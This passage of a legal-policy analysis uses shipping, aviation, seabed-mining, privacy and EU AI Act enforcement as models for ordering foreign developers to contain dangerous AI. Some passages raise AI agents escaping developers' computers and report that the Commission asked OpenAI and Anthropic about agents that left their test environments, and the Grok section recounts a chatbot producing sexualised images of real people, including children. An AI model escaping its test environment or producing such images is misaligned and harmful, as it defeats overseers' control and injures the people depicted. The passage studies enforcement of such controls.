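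A large market can change how owners build ships. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in Alaska, the United States decided in 1990 to require double hulls on tankers entering its ports and to phase out older ships over many years. Two years later, the International Maritime Organization made double hulls, or an equivalent design, the standard for new tankers.

Christoph argues that an AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and vary only the paperwork. A tanker built with a double hull keeps it when it sails to a port with weaker rules. Safety training built into a model's weights might likewise carry over to every country if separate versions were expensive. But a promise to answer a regulator's questions within a day is closer to paperwork, because the developer could keep it in one country and not in others.

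Port inspections do not affect a ship that stays away. After Western countries restricted trade in Russian oil in 2022, hundreds of mostly old tankers began carrying it to buyers who did not apply those restrictions. These ships could avoid European ports because Russia and its customers had ports of their own. A developer with enough customers and computers in its home state could ignore foreign inspectors in the same way.

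Detention also stops the dangerous object itself, which D cannot do by blocking traffic on its own networks. A closer equivalent would be for C to switch off the servers when D raises a serious concern, as a port authority detains a ship whose next voyage might damage another country's coast.

### Closing the sky to an airline

The Chicago Convention of 1944, which governs international civil aviation, has 193 parties and includes a way to punish a private company. If two governments disagree about how the convention applies, either can bring the dispute to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The Council decides by majority, no country has a veto, and the governments in the dispute may not vote. Either government can appeal the decision to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal.

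Under Article 87, if the Council then decides that an airline is not complying with a final ruling, every party must bar that airline from its airspace. This includes the airline's home state, though other countries can act without it. Under Article 88, a government that fails to meet its obligations loses its votes in ICAO.

The convention is stricter about appeals than Euratom was in the ANF Lingen case. A ruling that an airline is breaking the convention stays in force during an appeal unless the Council decides otherwise. But Article 87 refers to a "final decision", so the other countries would probably have to wait for the appeal to be decided before closing their airspace to the airline.

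The Council has never used Article 87. Governments have brought the Council only a handful of disputes since 1944, and they settled most of them or let them lapse. It first decided a dispute on the merits in May 2025, when it found that Russia had violated the convention in the 2014 shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which killed all 298 people on board. That decision concerned a state rather than an airline, and Russia appealed it in September 2025.

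In practice, governments decide for themselves which unsafe airlines to keep out. The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006 and can change it without asking ICAO. Many airlines are on the list because their home authorities do not supervise them properly, a reason similar to the one behind the banking rule introduced after BCCI.

An AI treaty could use Article 87 as a model by requiring every party to cut off a developer that defies a containment order. Cloud companies would stop renting it computers, and network operators would block its services. This could work even if the home state refused to help, as long as the developer depended on other countries. The procedure would have to be much faster than Article 87's, and the developer could still train on its own machines at home, much as a banned airline could keep flying domestic routes if its government ignored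 Article 87.

### Emergency orders on the seabed

The International Seabed Authority can give orders directly to a company, because each miner needs a contract with it as well as a sponsoring state. Article 162 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets the Authority's Council issue emergency orders that require a contractor to suspend or change its operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment.

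The Authority's rules on exploration for polymetallic nodules, metal-rich lumps on the ocean floor, set out the procedure. The contractor must promptly report an incident that threatens serious harm. The Secretary-General then takes temporary measures, which can last up to 90 days while the Council considers what to do. If the contractor does not promptly obey an emergency order, the Council must take practical measures itself or arrange for someone else to do so.

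A containment treaty could copy much of this, especially the official who can act before the full Council meets. The Authority has no fleet, though, so it would need governments' help to stop a mining ship. Its 36-member Council first seeks consensus. If that fails, it can decide by a two-thirds vote, unless a majority in any of four groups of members objects. One group is made up of four of the largest investors in seabed mining, so three governments with money at stake could block a suspension. Nobody has yet mined commercially under the Authority, and the emergency power remains largely untested.

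### The Metals Company goes to Washington

The more basic weakness is that the United States never joined the convention. A 1980 American law allows the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) to license American companies to mine the international seabed, as NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* explains. On 24 April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order to promote such mining.

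The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, already had exploration contracts with the Authority through two subsidiaries. Nauru sponsored one, Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsored the other. After the executive order, the company sought American permits for many of the same areas through a third subsidiary, TMC USA. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) notes that the 1980 law is valid inside the United States but its legality under international law is disputed.

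As with BCCI, different regulators oversaw different companies in the group. The Authority had contracts with the companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, while the US government regulated TMC USA. An emergency order to NORI would not cover a ship working for TMC USA under an American permit, even if both companies wanted to mine the same nodules.

In July 2025 the Authority's Council began an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their contracts. A lawyer told RNZ (2025) that the Council could suspend or terminate the company's contracts if it found a violation. NORI called the decision to begin the inquiry unlawful. In March 2026 the Authority's legal and technical experts singled out two contractors for further questions. NORI sued in June, a few days after its answers were due.

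NORI asked the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which gave the 2011 opinion on sponsoring states, to halt the inquiry. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order in Case Concerning an Inquiry* (2026) summarises the unanimous order of 18 July, which let the inquiry continue but required the Authority to follow due process, explain its questions and give NORI a reasonable time to answer. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026), the proceedings by NORI and its Tongan sister company were the first contentious cases brought before the Chamber.

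The sequence seems fair to a company that might lose its contract, and the extra delay mattered little in an inquiry that had already lasted a year. A containment order could not wait for the same exchange of questions and answers.

NORI's 15-year contract was about to expire, which gave the Authority its best chance to apply pressure. Two days after the court's order, the Council agreed to renew the contract for five years from 22 July, according to the International Seabed Authority (2026). Governments stressed that this was "not a sign of approval", Oceanographic Magazine reported. The Authority had found that NORI met the renewal criteria, and had promised the Chamber that it would keep the renewal separate from the inquiry. This was probably the correct way to treat NORI's application, but it also meant that the group kept its rights under the international system while trying to leave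 that system.

Greenpeace International (2026) complained in August that the inquiry has no clear deadline. The Council next meets in March 2027, and its rules for commercial mining remain unfinished after twelve years of work.

By early December 2026, The Metals Company did not have an American mining permit either. TMC USA had combined its requests for exploration and commercial mining into one application in March. In November, Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision by mid-December. According to Hupp's (2026) account of the company's quarterly call, *TMC the metals (NASDAQ:TMC) Announces Quarterly Earnings Results, Hits Expectations*, that decision concerns only certification, a preliminary step. An environmental review and more public comment would follow. Litigation may add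 another delay, since conservation groups sued NOAA on 30 September for certifying a TMC USA exploration application. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says that NOAA withheld documents the public was entitled to see.

Other companies are following the same route. By October 2026 the areas claimed under American law rivalled in size those the Authority had licensed, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (2026). An American permit for one company would show the others that a miner can do without the Authority if a powerful non-party supports it.

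The convention's members still have some leverage. They have promised not to recognise rights to minerals taken from the international seabed outside the convention's rules. The Metals Company plans to work with Allseas, an offshore contractor based in Switzerland, and may process its first nodules at a plant in Japan. Both countries are parties to the convention and could object. But Japan's government plans to pay up to half the cost of adapting the plant, according to Hupp, so it seems more interested in the metal than in defending the Authority's monopoly.

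### Who can act when the home state will not

| Case | Who receives the order | Who carries it out | What happens when a powerful state stays out |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCCI | The bank, from several national authorities | Courts, liquidators and supervisors in each country | The United States only observed the college, but acted against the offices on its soil |
| FATF | No firm; members list a country | Banks, under national law | Consensus makes a major member very hard to list |
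| Port inspections | The ship's master and owner | Port authorities | Its ships meet the same standards in foreign ports, or avoid those ports |
| Chicago Convention | The airline that defied a ruling | Every party, by closing its airspace | The airline could keep flying at home and over countries that ignore the ruling |
| Seabed Authority | The contractor | The contractor, or the Council with outside help | The outside state can license mining in the same areas |

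Port inspections are the strongest model for dealing with non-parties because they don't need the flag state's cooperation. The seabed system is more ambitious, with direct orders to companies and a specialised court, but its orders apply only to what its contracts cover. An AI treaty with strong emergency powers would have the same weakness if the United States or China stayed out and a developer moved its work to a subsidiary in that country.

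Banks have more reason to obey foreign supervisors because they need access to other countries' markets and payment systems every day. AI developers vary more in how much they depend on other countries. One that owns its data centres at home may still rely on advanced chips from Taiwan, which are made with machines from the Netherlands, so those two governments could limit what it builds next. They could do little about the chips it already has or an agent already running on them.

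## 2000 to 2026: national regulators against foreign internet and AI companies

A port inspector can keep a ship from sailing, but an internet company can serve a country, or harm people in it, without sending anything there that an official could hold. Courts and regulators have still ordered such companies to change their behaviour, usually because the harm occurred in their own country. Some companies obeyed within days, while one has ignored about €100 million in fines.

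### Yahoo, Equustek and worldwide delisting

In 2000 two French anti-racism groups sued Yahoo because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, and French criminal law forbids the display of such objects. That November a Paris judge gave the company three months to keep French users out, with a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day after that if it failed to comply. Yahoo had a subsidiary in Paris but ran the auctions from the United States, and it said it could not tell where its users were. The court's experts estimated that it could recognise about 70 per cent of French users from their internet addresses, and nearly 90 per cent if it also asked them.

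Yahoo banned Nazi items from its auctions worldwide in January 2001, though it denied that the French order was the reason. It also asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable, and won later that year on free-speech grounds. An appeals court dismissed the case in 2006, partly because the French groups had never tried to collect the penalties.

In the Canadian case, Equustek, a maker of networking equipment in British Columbia, accused a distributor, Datalink, of selling Equustek's products as its own. Datalink left the province, ignored several court orders and kept selling online from an unknown location. Google removed 345 of Datalink's pages from its Canadian search site but left them on its other sites. A court in British Columbia then ordered Google to remove them everywhere. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in June 2017 by seven votes to two, reasoning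 that Google did business in the province and that a removal limited to Canada would not stop the sales.

Google went to a federal court in California, which ruled in November 2017 that Equustek could not enforce the Canadian order in the United States, because American law protects search engines from liability for other people's content. In 2018 the Canadian court refused to lift its order, because American law did not require Google to list Datalink's pages and Google could therefore obey both courts.

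In 2016 France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €100,000 for removing certain search results about individuals from its European sites but not from its other sites. Ruling on the dispute in September 2019, the European Court of Justice held that EU law requires removal throughout the European Union, and steps to discourage users there from reaching the results on other sites, but not removal worldwide. The Court noted that many countries do not recognise this right to removal or balance it differently against the public's interest in information. It left national authorities free to order worldwide removal in suitable cases.

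### Clearview AI: five fines and no payment

Clearview AI is a New York company that copies photographs of faces from social media, news sites and other public web pages. Its software turns each face into a set of numbers. A police officer uploads a picture of a suspect, and the system returns similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. By May 2025 the database held more than 60 billion images, according to Vlačihová's Czech article *60 miliard tváří*.

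The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers a company outside the EU if it monitors the behavior of people in the EU. The Library of Congress' *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) explains how the Dutch regulator applied this rule to Clearview. Britain kept almost the same rule when it left the EU.

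| Country | Decision | Fine | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million | Appeal still running in October 2026 |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | No reply at any stage |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 | No proof of compliance |
| Netherlands | May 2024 | €30.5 million | No objection filed, no payment |

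These figures come from the regulators themselves, partly through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the EU's national authorities together. The EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2022) covers the Italian case, and its *Hellenic DPA fines Clearview AI 20 million euros* (2022) covers the Greek one. France imposed the second penalty because Clearview sent no proof within the two months it was given that it had stopped collecting French residents' data and deleted what it held, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). The Dutch regulator threatened further penalties of up to €5.1 million if the violations continued. Clearview never objected to the Dutch decision and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*.

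Clearview says it has no premises or customers in the EU and does nothing there that would make EU law apply. It has also said compliance is impossible, because a photograph does not show whether someone is French. But it told the Hamburg regulator that it had deleted certain data, which is hard to reconcile with either argument.

Even delivering the fines was difficult. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia, describes how the Greek regulator sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York. According to a consular document from September 2024, no representative of Clearview came to receive it. Clearview had also never appointed a representative in the EU who could receive such papers, although EU law requires foreign companies like Clearview to do so.

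Even if Clearview had accepted the papers, the Greek tax office would have had nothing to seize, and no treaty obliges the United States to collect a European privacy fine. The Greek regulator knew this, and one official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment." The regulator had considered a reprimand but chose the maximum penalty as a public signal.

Solomon found in April 2025 that Clearview had paid nothing toward its fines. In June 2026, Vlačihová put the total at €107 million and described the fines as still unenforced. No payment had become public by late 2026.

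### Other ways to reach Clearview

Regulators have had more success against Clearview's customers. In 2021 the Swedish regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 for using the service. AFP's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024) reported that the Dutch regulator had banned its use in the Netherlands and threatened Dutch organisations with "hefty fines". People in the EU can apparently open Clearview's tool only by disguising their location. This has probably cost the company European sales, but American police can still search the European faces in its database.

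The Dutch regulator has also investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers. Violating the relevant Austrian provisions could lead to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A complaint only asks prosecutors to act. If they did, Clearview's executives would risk arrest in Europe, as Lieutenant Demons of the *Lotus* did in Turkey, but could avoid it by staying out of Europe.

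Clearview complains of European overreach, but in the United States, where opponents could take its money through the courts, it has negotiated seriously. In 2022 it settled a case under Illinois's strict biometric data law by agreeing not to sell its database to most private companies anywhere in the country. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gave the plaintiffs a 23 per cent stake in Clearview, worth about $52 million.

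### Clearview in the British courts

Clearview did appeal in Britain, and at first it won. In October 2023 a tribunal found that the company's work was related to monitoring people in Britain, which would normally bring it under British law. But because Clearview's clients were foreign police and security agencies, the tribunal held that the work fell outside the law's subject matter. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law in Britain, therefore had no power to issue the fine or the accompanying order. *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*, by the barristers' chambers 11KBW, summarises the 2023 ruling.

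The Commissioner appealed to the Upper Tribunal, which reversed the result on 6 October 2025. According to the tribunal's official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the exemption covers activities that EU member states kept for themselves and does not extend to a private company merely because its clients perform state functions. The judges also read "behavioural monitoring" broadly. It can include automatically collecting and sorting data for possible later use, even if no human is watching. A company whose data processing is related to its clients' monitoring falls under the law even if it does no monitoring itself.

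The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified, then in December gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026.

According to Privacy International, a charity supporting the Commissioner, Clearview argued there that it does not monitor anyone, that its work is not related to its clients' monitoring in the way the law requires, and that work for foreign states is exempt in any case. The charity replied that if Clearview itself monitors people, the third argument does not arise (Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). The third argument matters most to AI developers, many of which sell to their own governments. If it succeeds, a foreign developer could argue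 that some of its government work lies outside British data law.

Clearview also told the court that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). If the company really cannot tell which faces are British, the only certain way to comply would be to delete all of them.

More than four years after the fine, the courts were still deciding whether the Commissioner had the power to impose it. A win for the Commissioner would confirm Britain's jurisdiction to prescribe but would not give British officials access to a server or bank account in the United States.

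### DeepSeek in Italy

On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese AI company DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. Millions of people had downloaded the chatbot within days of its worldwide launch. DeepSeek replied two days later that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and the same day ordered the company to immediately stop processing Italian users' data (Garante, *Intelligenza artificiale*, 2025).

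DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but its website was still reachable after the order, according to Xataka On's *Italy Blocks DeepSeek*. The Garante had given OpenAI a similar order in 2023. OpenAI wanted European customers and did not dispute that the law applied. OpenAI itself withdrew ChatGPT from Italy, then restored it about a month later after making changes.

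DeepSeek was more cooperative with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority (AGCM). In June 2025 the AGCM began investigating whether the company failed to warn users that its chatbot can invent information. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek* (2026) reported in January that the AGCM had closed the case after DeepSeek offered binding commitments. Besides warnings, DeepSeek promised to use further training to reduce false answers, which the AGCM called "an experiment in self-correction for AI models", according to PPC Land's *Italy forces DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI to warn users about hallucinations*. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the measures.

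The same two Chinese companies denied in January 2025 that European law applied to them, but in December they accepted binding duties from an Italian authority. The most likely explanation is that the AGCM's terms were less burdensome. The Garante wanted DeepSeek to stop serving Italians until it had satisfied a long list of legal requirements, whereas the AGCM let the company propose its own remedy and remain in the market.

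Neither regulator's action affected the copies of DeepSeek's models that people had already downloaded. The company publishes its weights, so an Italian firm can run them on its own computers without sending any data to China. Running the models locally might even be an improvement for the Garante, which was worried about Italians' data, but leaving those copies in use would be a failure if the model itself were the danger.

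### Grok's sexualised images

In December 2025, users of the social network X discovered that they could upload photographs of real people and tell Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress them. Grok produced thousands of such images an hour, some of children, according to Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like*.

Governments responded quickly in January and February 2026, using whatever powers they had. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act. France widened an existing criminal inquiry and searched X's offices in Paris. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok. India demanded reports on compliance, and Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images. California's attorney general also sent xAI a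 formal demand to stop, so the company faced action in its home country as well as abroad.

In mid-January xAI began to prevent such images in places where they are illegal. X also announced that Grok's account on the network would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, wherever the user lived. National pressure therefore changed the product, although only after weeks in which the harm continued. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access to Grok once X had promised better safeguards, so the blocks also served as a bargaining tool. Just Security treats the location-based restriction as the minimum possible response and argues that governments could not have stopped the images without effective international coordination, which seems too strong given that X applied its own restriction worldwide.

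A country-by-country restriction depends on where the user is, so it may not protect a country's residents from users abroad. When Indonesia blocked Grok, a user in another country could still upload a photograph of an Indonesian woman. Her government could do nothing about that without help from xAI or from the country where the user lived.

### When the home state takes the company's side

American courts often enforce foreign judgments over ordinary debts, but not foreign fines. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the rule in 1825: "The Courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." European courts generally treat American fines the same way. According to a 2021 study for the EDPB, described by Solomon, GDPR fines might be unenforceable abroad for this reason. The study suggested formal agreements between regulators and treating serious violations as cross-border crimes.

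Without a treaty, a regulator can ask its foreign counterpart for voluntary help. Italy's Garante asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to help it officially notify Clearview of the fine, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*, and France has reportedly approached the FTC too. But in August 2025 the FTC's chairman warned large American technology companies that they might break American law if they censored Americans or weakened their privacy to satisfy European or British rules.

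The White House has been even more hostile. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes, fines and regulations that burden American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on digital services, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. In December the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. The US government then threatened to restrict European service companies, including the AI developer Mistral. It also barred a former European commissioner and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States.

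The pressure continued in 2026, alongside wider American opposition to global AI governance. In February the State Department told its diplomats to lobby against foreign laws that restrict how American companies handle data. In April the Justice Department refused to help the French investigation of X, according to the Wall Street Journal. French police could search X's Paris offices without American help, but they needed it to obtain evidence or testimony in the United States.

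A dispute over Apple shows how American pressure can narrow an order. In January 2025 Britain secretly ordered Apple to give British authorities access to encrypted cloud backups, reportedly for users anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption to British customers instead of weakening it for everyone. After months of American objections, the US director of national intelligence said in August that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. Later reports described a new order limited to British users. The United States was defending Americans' privacy, and it might not fight as hard for a developer whose model was out of control. Strong American opposition would be more likely if the developer denied the danger and the order would also help a Chinese rival.

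The effect of the threats is hard to measure, partly because nobody outside the regulators can count the cases they decided not to open. The Commission still fined X, and it fined Google nearly €3 billion in September 2025. Canada gave way over a tax, but a government may defend a safety rule more stubbornly.

China can obstruct foreign regulators as well. Its Data Security Law bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. DeepSeek stores user data on servers in China, according to The Record's *Italy blocks Chinese AI tool DeepSeek over privacy concerns*. A European investigator who asked for those records might therefore need Beijing's consent.

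### Which companies obey

Brazil's dispute with X is the best evidence that a company's interest in a market can matter more to enforcement than whether it has an office there. In August 2024 X closed its Brazilian office after a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, ordered it to suspend certain user accounts. Moraes had internet providers block X, which had about 20 million Brazilian users, and froze the local bank accounts of Starlink, another of Elon Musk's businesses. After several weeks, X suspended the user accounts, appointed a legal representative and paid fines of about $5 million, and the service returned in October. X had no staff left in Brazil when it complied, but it wanted its users back and Musk had other assets there.

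Italy fined Character Technologies, an American chatbot company, €158,000 in July 2026, partly because it was late in appointing an EU representative, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The company did appoint one, which Clearview has refused to do since its first European cases.

A local office makes a company easier to sue but does not guarantee quick payment. Many large American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. By September 2026, the Irish data protection regulator had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before it becomes payable, and companies can appeal for years. Ireland will probably collect much of this money eventually, because the companies have assets and a business to protect there, but Greece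 has no similar prospect with Clearview.

Companies that need a market therefore tend to comply at least partly, while those with no business or assets there can ignore a fine. Companies also tend to resist more when the demand is larger. Google gave up a few hundred search results, and OpenAI gave up one country for a month. Clearview says that an order to delete data could end its business, and a company facing such an order might resist even if it had an office in London. A developer that has borrowed billions to build a data centre might see an order to stop training a frontier model in a similar way.

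Well-known cases are a poor sample. They probably make companies look more defiant than they are, because when a company quietly removes a page or changes a setting after a regulator's letter, the result is no judgment and usually no news story. Regulators may also not pursue companies they have no hope of finding. PimEyes, a face search engine that Solomon's sources believe is registered in Belize, has drawn far fewer fines than Clearview. And because companies usually open offices where they earn money, it is hard to tell whether they comply because they have staff in a country or because they want its customers.

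Companies could also comply with most of these orders one country at a time. A court that wants to hide a web page from French users can accept a block that applies only in France, even if some people get around it. The EU has been able to restrict general-purpose models' access to its market since August 2026, but such a restriction does not contain a system running elsewhere.

Of these companies, Clearview is most like the developer in the water company example, because it affects people in countries where it sells nothing. State D would have no customers to warn or local accounts to freeze.

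## 2023 to August 2026: what AI laws let regulators order

The regulators who fined Clearview and ordered DeepSeek to stop applied privacy laws that do not deal with dangerous models. Since 2023 the European Union, China and two American states have adopted rules specifically for AI. The EU's AI Act gives officials the widest powers over foreign developers, including the power to remove a model from the European market. But a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies that early.

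### Whom the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Article 2 covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company does this when it first makes the model available there as part of a commercial activity, even for free. An American developer that offers Europeans a free chatbot therefore has to follow the Act.

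The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act presumes this risk in any model that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must assess and reduce the risk, and must notify the European Commission when it knows it is developing such a model.

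The Act applies to developers that do business in Europe, and causing harm there is not enough by itself. Suppose that D, the country with the water company, belongs to the EU, and that the developer has no European customers. D could cite a separate rule for AI systems, meaning models combined with the software that lets them do things, which covers foreign systems whose output "is used in the Union". But it would be hard to argue that a water company uses the output of an agent that is attacking it. Even if a court agreed, the rules for systems would apply, whereas the Commission's main powers concern models on the market. The GDPR is broader in this respect, since it covered Clearview for monitoring Europeans even though the company sold them nothing.

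Under Article 54, a developer outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a general-purpose model on the market there. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required documents, keeps copies for ten years and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A representative that believes the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the office why. Developers that release their models under an open licence are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

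A representative would have made it easier for the Greek regulator to deliver its fine to Clearview, but would not have ensured that the fine was paid. The representative can be a small firm with no control over the model, and the developer itself is liable for the Act's fines on model developers.

### From a request for documents to a recall

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over model developers on 2 August 2026. Three of these powers are in *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*, which the Commission has published online.

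Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents a developer must keep and any other information it needs to check compliance. If that information is not enough, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states, but Article 92 does not require a court warrant. The developer has to provide access through an API (a connection that lets outside software use the model) or other technical means, and may have to hand over source code.

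Under Article 93, the Commission can tell a developer to meet its basic duties. If an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU, it can tell the developer to reduce that risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but a developer that refuses can face a fine.

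Withdrawal and recall can contain an AI system, but only in Europe. The EU AI Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching the market, and its definition of recall includes disabling a system that customers already have.

A demand to reduce risk could have wider effects, because Article 93 does not list the permitted measures. The Commission might tell a developer to protect the weights better, which would help little unless the demand also covered copies outside Europe. It might also tell the developer to limit an agent's internet access. But the Commission can make such a demand only after evaluating the model, which takes time.

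According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) estimates that 3 per cent would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. Article 101 sets the same limit for every violation, including withholding information or access, for which Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent. Because the limit depends on turnover, a developer that has raised far more money than it earns would face a fine that is small relative to its spending on training.

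### Emergency measures since August 2026

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) in the Future of Life Institute's online collection of AI Act texts.

The regulation defines access much more broadly than the Act does. The Commission can ask for the weights and for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and it can have at least the same access as the developer's own employees. Evaluators can inspect and change the system's state during testing. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company cannot watch what the evaluators do. It may appoint outside experts as evaluators after checking whether they share owners or staff with the developer or have had recent contracts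 with it.

If the model runs on servers in Oregon, the evaluators would probably connect to it from Brussels. That avoids sending officials to the United States, but van Benthem and colleagues describe a grey area when a state makes a company give access to a computer abroad. If the developer refuses, the Commission cannot force access, but it can fine the company or keep the model out of Europe.

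The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a violation at first sight. Interim measures are the EU's nearest equivalent to an emergency containment order because the regulation sets no minimum notice for them, whereas a developer that faces a fine gets at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings.

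A developer might go to court to challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures, because an implementing regulation is supposed to explain how existing powers work, and the articles on the Commission's powers and fines do not mention interim measures. It is also unclear what would happen if a developer ignored an interim measure. Article 101 allows a fine for refusing a measure under Article 93, but the interim power comes from the implementing regulation, so the Commission might have to prove the underlying violation before it could impose a fine. If a model turned out to be dangerous even though its developer had followed every rule, the Commission would have no violation to rely on and would have to use Article 93 instead.

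### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use a new model themselves before they sell it. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. Some models may never go on sale. Developers also use their best models to help build the next ones, and an agent doing this work could escape from the company's computers. Internal use became an urgent issue for the Commission in 2026, when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had left their test environments.

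The Act does not expressly say whether it covers internal use. On a narrow reading, a developer has no obligations under the Act for a general-purpose model that stays inside the company, however dangerous the model is. Article 2 applies to AI systems that a company places on the market or puts "into service", but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. The Act's definition of such models excludes those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service.

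The broader reading starts from the fact that engineers usually connect a model to files, tools and other computers, which makes it part of an AI system. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 97* reproduces a paragraph from the Act's preamble under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's "own use in the Union", so an internal research agent could bring its model under the Act before any customer sees it.

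The same recital exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, accordingly denies them the exemption. The Commission's *General FAQ* also treats some internal use as covered, for example when it is essential to a service for customers.

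Article 2(6) also exempts models and systems that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo argues that few frontier models qualify, because a general-purpose model usually has several uses. Another paragraph of the preamble exempts product-oriented research only until the model or system goes on the market or into service.

To distinguish scientific research from product research, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law. Under that law, scientific research is controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it would be scientific research, and using a model to make the next training run more efficient would be product research. Pistillo admits that size is an imperfect test, since the Large Hadron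 Collider is enormous and purely scientific. Purpose is also a difficult test to apply, because a general discovery about AI may end up in next year's product.

The broader reading fits the Act's aims better. Under the narrow reading, the Act could cover a weak system that a company uses internally but miss the most capable general-purpose models. But the broader reading relies heavily on the preamble, which can help judges interpret the articles but cannot override them.

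It also has a geographical limit. If engineers in San Francisco use an agent on American computers, and nobody uses it in Europe, there is no "own use in the Union". Pistillo suggests that the Act might still apply if the developer sent the agent's research results to staff in Europe who then used them. That argument would not apply to a developer with no European office.

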